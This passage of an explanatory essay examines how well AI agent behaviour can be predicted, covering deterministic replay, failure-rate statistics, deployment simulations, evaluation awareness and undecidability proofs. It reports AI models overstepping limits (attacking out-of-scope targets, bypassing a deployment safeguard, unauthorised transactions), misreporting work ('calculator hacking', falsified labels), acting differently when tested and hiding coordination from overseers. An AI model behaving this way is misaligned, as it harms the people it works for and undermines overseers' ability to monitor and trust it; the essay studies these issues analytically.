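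Speed is still the main drawback. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition can cut a server's text output by up to 74%. Their alternative pads each batch to a constant size with dummy entries, so that the fast routines always add in the same order. It recovers much of the lost speed, but they designed it for large offline jobs, and it does poorly when a server has few requests. *LLM-42* (2026) considers the case in which only some customers need exact results, and reports that a single deterministic request in a batch of eleven cut the whole batch's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification, and rarely for live customers.

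A developer who is willing to pay can therefore get the same arithmetic twice, at least on a supported model and matching hardware.

### How small differences grow over a long run

Even an almost exact copy usually isn't good enough for predicting a long run. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a different action from the original. The chance that the two still agree after 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that they diverge is about 87%. To reduce the chance of divergence to 5%, the developer would need a copy that differs at only about one step in 3,900.

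This calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally likely to go wrong, but neither is true of real steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. When two runs of the same task differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is partly because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones took about three tool calls on average. The rate also varies widely between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model's runs differed by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Longer runs tended to produce more distinct sequences of actions, as the calculation predicts.

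Many differences between runs are harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and two runs can word a search differently and find the same file. Yagubyan found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them, such as search terms and message wording. Success was significantly related to variation in the choice and order of tools, but not to variation in these details. The half of the cases with the more consistent tool choice and order succeeded 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. The finding about details is less reassuring for the retailer, since a lookup and a mass deletion may differ only in such details.

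If one in 50 divergences mattered, the 1% rate would lead to at least one that mattered in about 4% of 200-step runs. That would be tolerable for many jobs, but about 390 of every 10,000 runs would still differ from the copy's run in a way that mattered.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected coding runs that show how much chance can affect the result. Runs of the same task often split within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. With five attempts at each task in a second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about 37% of tasks. Its overall score varied much less, between 31.6% and 37.0% over ten full rounds.

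### The responses that have not arrived yet

If the developer uses exact arithmetic and fixes the seed, a copy with the same history will choose the same next action, but the action after that also depends on the environment's reply. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what tools return can make runs diverge even when the model always takes its top-scoring token.

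In the retailer's case, the database's response depends on how full the disk is at that moment, which depends on what customers have bought and what other programs have written to the disk. If the disk fills up at 9:04, a copy that finished at 9:00 did not receive the error. It may have built the index and reported success.

The developer could connect the copy to the live database so that it gets real responses, but then the copy can change real data. If it deletes the sales records, the developer learns what the agent would do only after the records are gone. Connecting the copy to a duplicate database avoids the damage, but the duplicate may respond differently from the live database. If the duplicate is on a larger disk, for example, the copy may not run out of space and so may never have to decide whether to delete the records.

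A developer could also run a copy just one step ahead of the original, but this would gain little. Given the same history, the copy would produce exactly the tool call that the original is about to request, and the developer could read that request from the original before the harness carries it out. Faster hardware might put the copy a few seconds ahead, but it would then have to wait for the same reply from the database as the original.

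An exact copy predicts perfectly when the whole input exists in advance. If the retailer wants a model to sort 10,000 stored customer letters overnight, with no tools and no new information, the developer can run the job once, read every result and know what a second run will produce. This method fails for an agent on a live system because some of the agent's input doesn't exist yet when the copy runs, whatever the theoretical limits on prediction turn out to be.

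### Replay after an incident

Deterministic inference is more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent deleted the records on Tuesday, and the retailer had logged the prompt, the seed and every response from the database. The developer can feed these logs to the same weights and get the same delete command. Qin and colleagues note that without determinism, an operator cannot reproduce a request without also recreating what else the server was doing at the time.

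A log shows what the agent did, but replay lets investigators remove the disk error or reword the employee's request and see whether the agent still deletes anything. They can also record the network's internal activity, which probably nobody saved at the time. If the replay isn't exact, they can't be sure whether a change in behaviour came from their edit or from rounding.

An investigator who replays a run from the fortieth step gives the model all the earlier text at once, although the server originally produced much of it token by token. Qin and colleagues also tested this difference, and one version of SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons on Llama 3.1-8B. Outsiders may also be unable to supply the same input. Anthropic ties the recorded reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2 to the account that produced it and any linked accounts. If someone resends the conversation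 from an unrelated account, the service drops the reasoning and answers anyway, so the model works from a shorter history than before.

### Rehearsing one proposed action

Rehearsal works much better for a single action the agent has already proposed, because the developer only has to find out what the command would do.

Suppose the agent requests a command that deletes "temporary" rows from the sales table. The command looks harmless, but the harness first runs it on a recent copy of the database and counts the missing rows. If 31 million of the 40 million rows are gone, a gate can block the real command. The harness could also test the command on the live database by running the deletion inside a transaction, checking the count and then rolling the transaction back. This avoids relying on an outdated copy, though it may lock the table during the check.

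A test run is only as accurate as its simulation of whatever the action affects. Developers can fairly easily duplicate a database and see the effect of a deletion at once. If the agent proposes an email to 50,000 customers, they can use a simulated mail server to check the wording and the number of recipients, but not to find out how many customers will cancel their orders after reading it.

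## What testing before release can and cannot forecast

Before releasing a coding agent, a developer can run it on thousands of practice jobs and count how often it deletes records without permission. The developer can then use that count to estimate how often the agent will do this in live runs. The estimate can be wrong because there were too few tests or because live runs differ from the tests. Running more tests of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

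### The rule of three

Suppose the agent deletes records without permission in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

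(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. If *N* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. If customers then start 10 million runs a day, the agent could fail up to about 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, because the bound is the highest failure rate the tests do not rule out, not a best estimate. To show by testing alone that the agent fails no more than once a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests, which is as many runs as customers start in three days.

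Some failures are so rare that testing before release can miss them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations during 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, and at that rate 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of showing none. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, because these were hacking exercises and Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment.

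The rule understates the possible failure rate when the tests resemble one another. If the developer builds 10,000 tests by running 100 scenarios 100 times each, it learns a lot about those scenarios but has sampled only 100 of them. Even if the agent passes every test, it could reliably fail in up to 3% of the scenarios it will meet.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Counting passes and failures doesn't record how likely each failure was. If the agent deletes no records during a test, the test counts as a pass whether the chance of deletion was 20% or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures before any occur.

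For each test query, researchers measure the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can generate many answers to the same query, or use the model's token probabilities to compute the chance of one particular bad answer. They then concentrate on the riskiest queries, which often account for much of the danger. The riskiest query in a set of 1,000 is usually riskier than the riskiest in a set of 100, and the researchers found that this maximum risk grows in a regular pattern as the set gets larger.

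Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The pattern is roughly

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c n*^(−*k*),

where the researchers fit *c* and *k* to the ten riskiest test queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the top query in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln *Q* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecasts are:

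| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 tests would now have good reason to expect some after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with almost three quarters of the time for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin,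 but a developer who knows that a failure is likely to appear can look for its cause before release.

The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given different standing instructions, would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. On average, the team's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05. The questions were multiple-choice, and the team warns that answers to them may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

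The method, like the rule of three, assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. If the retailer's developer never tested the agent on a full disk, extending the curve to a billion queries would forecast only the worst case among a billion jobs on disks with free space. The assumption can also fail when attackers change their requests in response to the model, or when customers give a more capable model new kinds of work.

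### Checking forecasts after release

OpenAI researchers have since compared forecasts with what models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the rate of each kind as its forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

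In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The simulation's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need warning about those categories, but the sample is small.

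The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live software, and estimate that with identical software the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies.

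Agents are harder to simulate because their next action depends on replies from tools. Williams and colleagues had a second model generate these replies, and gave it the original code files, read-only access to network services and records of past tool calls. When a judge model tried to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Even a realistic reply, however, can differ from the one the live agent will receive.

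Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outside researchers could also use. Their forecasts were within about a factor of three of real rates on average, but the errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as for the others.

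Even a perfect simulation can miss behaviours that are rare relative to its size. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour must occur about 0.003% of the time to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. New kinds of failure are harder to find than those the developer already counts. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would detect a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 live conversations, they could therefore rule out new kinds only above a rate of about 0.003%, while zero sightings of a known kind would have ruled out rates above about 0.0004%. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

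### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Test results can also mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

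Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It labelled simulations that started from real conversations as tests at rates much closer to that for live use, which is one of the method's main advantages.

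A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. Testers check for this by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being evaluated so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

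Other developers have the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. How often such remarks appear depends on the test as well as the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, and argues that safety results hold only for the kind of context in which testers obtained them.

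These rates probably understate awareness, because a model can recognise that it is being tested without writing so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results on how much awareness changes behaviour. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI's data suggest that awareness does not explain all of Astra's improvement. In simulated coding work, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about 53% less often than Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the monitor flagged Astra about 57% less often.

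A model could behave worse in a test than in real use because it treats the consequences as imaginary, though people usually worry about the reverse. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If the model attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the attacks would be weaker evidence of danger. But models can also be wrong about this. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation, while the test systems had live internet access.

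### The same weights in a different set-up

A model's propensity also depends on its instructions, its harness and the task. The July 2026 incident began in a research environment, where OpenAI was running agents on hacking exercises without its usual production safeguards. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. In its August technical report, OpenAI found that this propensity could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with its production harness and standing instructions. The experiments were preliminary, and the reduction may be much smaller in other cases.

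Even so, an effect this large makes it risky to apply a failure rate from one set-up to another. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests with its production software, sees no failures, and concludes that the failure rate is below 0.03%. If its researchers then run the same model with minimal instructions and it fails 100 times as often, the rate there could be as high as 3%. Conversely, a team that removes safeguards to measure a model's full abilities may greatly overestimate how often it will misbehave for customers. The developer also does not choose every set-up, because the retailer writes its own instructions for the coding agent and can connect the model to a different harness.

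Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change a model's behavior. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model's weights were the same in both cases. The retailer therefore has good reason to tell its agent plainly not to delete sales records, though two attacks in 500 runs would still be far too many on a live system.

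OpenAI's investigation found that difficult tasks and long effort also increased misbehaviour. The 898 hacking exercises included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an improvised channel. Agents were also more likely to use that channel when they could reason at greater length. A test suite of short, solvable tasks would therefore have underestimated the rate of misbehaviour.

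A model can get a perfect score on one test and still fail a similar one. After the incident, OpenAI gave models especially hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and the 60 attacks the UK institute recorded support the warning. With enough runs, the rule of three would give a low upper bound on Astra's attack rate in OpenAI's test, but that bound would not apply to the institute's test.

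### What developers can do with a failure rate

Developers can make many decisions, such as whether a new model is safer to deploy than the old one, without knowing which run will go wrong. OpenAI simulated Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised a serious flag in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. A serious flag means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the deployment script and tried to deploy the changes. OpenAI cautions that internal work differs from customers' work, so the comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves.

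A company can also use a rate to plan how many people it needs to review flags. If it runs 200,000 coding tasks a day and expects the same 0.063%, it should plan for about 125 serious flags a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 hours, or three people on eight-hour shifts. Forecasts of this kind can be wrong by a factor of five, so the company should also know where to find about 13 people at short notice. OpenAI's internal monitoring pages staff who can stop the work, so the number of people on call matters as much as the quality of the monitor.

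Forecasting different kinds of failure helps a developer decide which actions should require approval. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, using deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With standing instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and took no destructive actions. The tests were adversarial, so the real rate is probably much lower, but the result is still a good reason to require approval before payments. The absence of destructive actions is not a good reason to let the agent delete records freely, because it could still delete something it shouldn't, and a single deletion could be very damaging.

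The same tests can show whether a safeguard is worth having. The approval instructions cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but cut Astra's only from 6.8% to 4.3%. A developer that measured the benefit on Sol and assumed it would be the same on Astra, the newer model, would have overestimated it.

After release, the developer can compare the forecast with live results. If the retailer's developer expected two unauthorised deletions in every 10,000 runs and finds 20, it has reason to restrict the agent while it looks for the cause. The cause might be a software change, a new kind of customer or a fault in the original tests. New evidence can also change broader risk assessments. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty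 after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

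## Whether prediction is impossible in principle

The obstacles described so far are practical, and better interpretability or larger simulations could reduce them. Some researchers argue that prediction would fail however far those methods advanced. One argument is that people cannot predict an agent smarter than themselves. Another comes from the theory of computation, where Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer certain questions about every program. Both arguments are partly right, but they support narrower conclusions than people often draw from them.

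### Vinge, Yudkowsky and the stronger chess player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote a story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried a similar story, and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes Vinge on this problem and sets out the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, developed from it.

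Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance, though anyone who knew its strength could predict that it would beat an ordinary player. As an agent gets better at something, observers become less sure of its actions and surer of the outcome. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky called this "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

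Uncertainty about Deep Blue's next chess move is different from uncertainty about a dice roll. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to play brilliantly and RandomBlue to play much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer gave a 2% chance, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

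A coding agent resembles both players. Training has made it good at finding steps that work, but its software usually draws tokens at random, and an unlucky draw can start it on a bad plan. If the retailer's agent unexpectedly starts copying the sales table to another server, the safety team cannot tell from the surprise alone whether the agent has found a clever way to work around the full disk or is making a mistake.

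A more intelligent agent can still be predictable at some tasks. For example, people know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can surprise them by playing it better.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper turns the idea into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
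3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument that prediction is impossible in principle is weak where it assumes that predicting a system's decisions requires being as intelligent as the system. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so get its exact moves. If a program did a billion simple operations for each move, and the person did one a second, a single move would take nearly 32 years, but the person would get the program's move even if they were a poor chess player.

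Whether this person is "as smart as" Deep Blue depends on what intelligence includes. If it includes speed or understanding, the person has predicted the move without being as intelligent, and line 3 is false. If only the answers count, anyone with enough paper and patience is as smart as any program they can work through by hand, and line 4 is no longer obviously true. A defender could correctly reply that a forecast that takes 32 years is useless, but then the argument is about speed, and people can buy faster computers. A developer who runs an exact copy of a model on stored input already gets the model's decisions in advance without becoming smarter.

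Even if every step of the proof is correct, it shows only that no person can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. Somebody might still predict 999 out of every 1,000, or predict the kind of action without its details. Yampolskiy says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that his result only limits its accuracy. He expects the limit to matter most for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer.

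His paper also quotes critics who thought much would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that people could predict much about superintelligent agents from the agents' values and economic rationality. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that forecasters could at least rule out some possibilities, such as those that break the laws of physics.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the idea of exclusion more precise. It considers an observer who can see an agent's decisions and their results but not its internal workings. If the agent is competent, the observer can sometimes rule out decisions that the evidence shows are worse than others. But just as one training record can fit two different agents, the paper constructs two internal models of the world that fit all the same observations and lead to opposite decisions once something in the environment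 changes. This limit applies even when the agent is no smarter than the observer, so it is more relevant to present systems than Yampolskiy's proof.

Today's agents are often hard to predict for reasons other than superior intelligence. For example, the retailer's agent might delete four years of records to free some disk space, a choice so foolish that its developers would not have expected it.

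### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The argument from computation applies to simple programs as well as intelligent ones. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that determines, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

His proof also works by contradiction. Suppose a programmer has a perfect halting checker, *D*, and writes a program *G* that takes the text of any program and runs *D* to check whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. *G* loops forever if *D* predicts that the program would halt, and halts if *D* predicts that it would loop. When the programmer gives *G* its own text, *G* does the opposite of what *D* predicts, so *D* cannot be perfect.

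If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. Confirming that a program never halts is harder, because one that is still running after a year might stop in the next second or never.

"Halting" here means that a program finishes by itself. The theorem does not imply that people cannot switch a computer off, because an operator can kill a program without knowing whether it would have finished.

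In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

### From halting to harm

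*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to dangerous AI. It describes a hypothetical procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D* and always determines correctly whether running the program will harm people. A control system could use it to block harmful programs and allow all others.

The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I*, runs *T* on *I* in isolation, and then harms people. The isolated run does no harm, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

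Anyone who had Harm could now solve the halting problem. To find out whether *T* halts on *I*, they would use Harm to check whether HaltHarm is dangerous when it receives *T* and *I*. A yes would mean that *T* halts, and a no would mean that it never does. Since Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, Harm cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a short program whose safety is unknown. Adapted to the retailer, the program checks the even numbers above two in order and deletes the sales table if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November, states that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, and a gate that could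 always determine whether such a program was safe would have to settle the conjecture.

The proof still applies if the checker is a more intelligent AI, because an AI is also a program. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the result to checkers that use current proposals for AI oversight, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge.

### Every program and one program

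The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

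Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, so checking the machine would involve checking every program it might run. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI would have little reason to run them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but that does not make people completely unpredictable.

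CSER is right about the logic, but its suggestion would limit a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. The retailer could give its agent a fixed set of database commands that always finish. These would be much easier to check, but the agent could not write a script for a problem that the commands did not cover.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* used "busy beavers", very simple machines that run for as long as possible before halting, to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. In 2021, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question by listing 181,385,789 five-state machines and deciding whether each one halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and a computer checked the whole proof.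 Alfonseca and colleagues had pointed out that such a result was possible, since the theorem rules out a single method for machines of every size but not a separate solution for each size. However, it took more than 40 years to get from the value for four-state machines to the value for five-state machines, and a five-state machine is vastly simpler than a language model.

The programs that defeat a checker may also be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, along with some he had designed to defeat a checker, and concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes in a coding agent's scripts, but less so if an attacker, or the agent itself, is trying to get a harmful script past the checker.

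Turing's result on the halting problem does not, on its own, show that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but a given AI model need not be one of the programs on which a good checker fails. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still uses Turing's result, along with Kurt Gödel's related theorems about mathematical proof, to argue that such models will be unpredictable.

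### Finite systems and the cost of checking them

Turing's proof concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, and real computers have neither. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to use these limits by building AI systems that always halt. A language model always halts when computing a single token, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs and examine each output.

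In practice, nobody could finish such a check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than any computer could try. Melo and colleagues accept this and mention methods that check whole regions of inputs at once, but do not apply them to a large language model.

Putting the model in a loop removes the guarantee that it will stop, because an agent might keep calling tools forever. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee. If the retailer allows its agent 200 tool calls and cuts off any command that takes longer than a minute, every run will end. A checker could then, in principle, consider every reply the database might give. But if each reply could be any sequence of 1,000 tokens, there would be 10^1,000,000 possible sets of replies.

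Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the model's output. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. If the judge always finishes and is always right, nothing unacceptable gets through, and nobody has to predict what the model will produce. They admit that writing the judge is the hard part. The retailer's judge would have to recognise a harmful database command from the command and its context, including whether the employee would have agreed to it.

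They also stress that a system that always halts is not necessarily safe. For example, an agent limited to 200 tool calls can still delete the sales table on its third call. Guaranteed halting only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that even when the prediction covers only a limited number of steps, a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as the program itself. Suppose a checker is always right about what a program will do in its first million steps, and never needs more than half a million steps to answer. A programmer can write a program that runs this checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "harmless", the program uses the half a million or so steps it has left to delete the table, so the checker is wrong about this program.

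In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but shows that the worst cases are probably intractable. Chess, for example, is finite and has a best result from every position, but no computer could examine all of its roughly 10^44 positions. He also proves that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems, however large. A developer who wants to check one system on known hardware does not need a guarantee that covers all possible systems.

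Gumbau Mezquita's point about change is stronger. If a system can rewrite itself freely, a certificate for the present version does not cover the next one, and no general method can determine in advance whether a modification will preserve safety. He concludes that only a narrow AI, which has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate. But his proof assumes that any modification is possible. Developers could limit a system to kinds of changes they have already shown to be safe, or keep it fixed and check each new version before release. The retailer's agent, for example, cannot change its own weights, though it can write new scripts.

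### Nayebi's undecidable and decidable cases

Nayebi applies the theory to shutdown. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, does not interfere with the off switch, and builds only successors that do the same. Nayebi proposes a design for such an agent, but also asks whether anyone could check if an agent altered by attackers would ever violate corrigibility.

Nayebi proves that no procedure can correctly test every agent and environment for corrigibility. The proof resembles the one for HaltHarm. For any program *P*, Nayebi describes an agent that does nothing unless *P* halts, in which case it takes one forbidden action. A perfect test for corrigibility would therefore reveal whether *P* halts.

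Nayebi then limits the question to whether the agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps, such as the next 1,000, rather than whether it will ever misbehave. He argues that a checker can determine this efficiently by simulating the agent many times, and he calls such short horizons a "decidable island".

This part of the argument is weaker than it sounds because the test in Nayebi's proof is looser than his definition of safety. By that definition, a safe agent has no chance of a violation within the time limit. The test adds random noise to the results, to protect privacy, and passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that resisted shutdown in 10% of runs would usually pass. A stricter threshold and more simulations would help, but by the rule of three, even many simulations without a violation cannot rule out a very low rate.

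Nayebi lists three practical responses to the general result. Developers can restrict themselves to kinds of agents they can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people will accept the restriction and favours the other two, while Melo and colleagues want developers to build checkable systems from the start. Nayebi's doubt is probably justified for coding agents as companies now use them, since much of their value comes from writing programs that nobody planned in advance.

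### Stopping a model before a predicted harm

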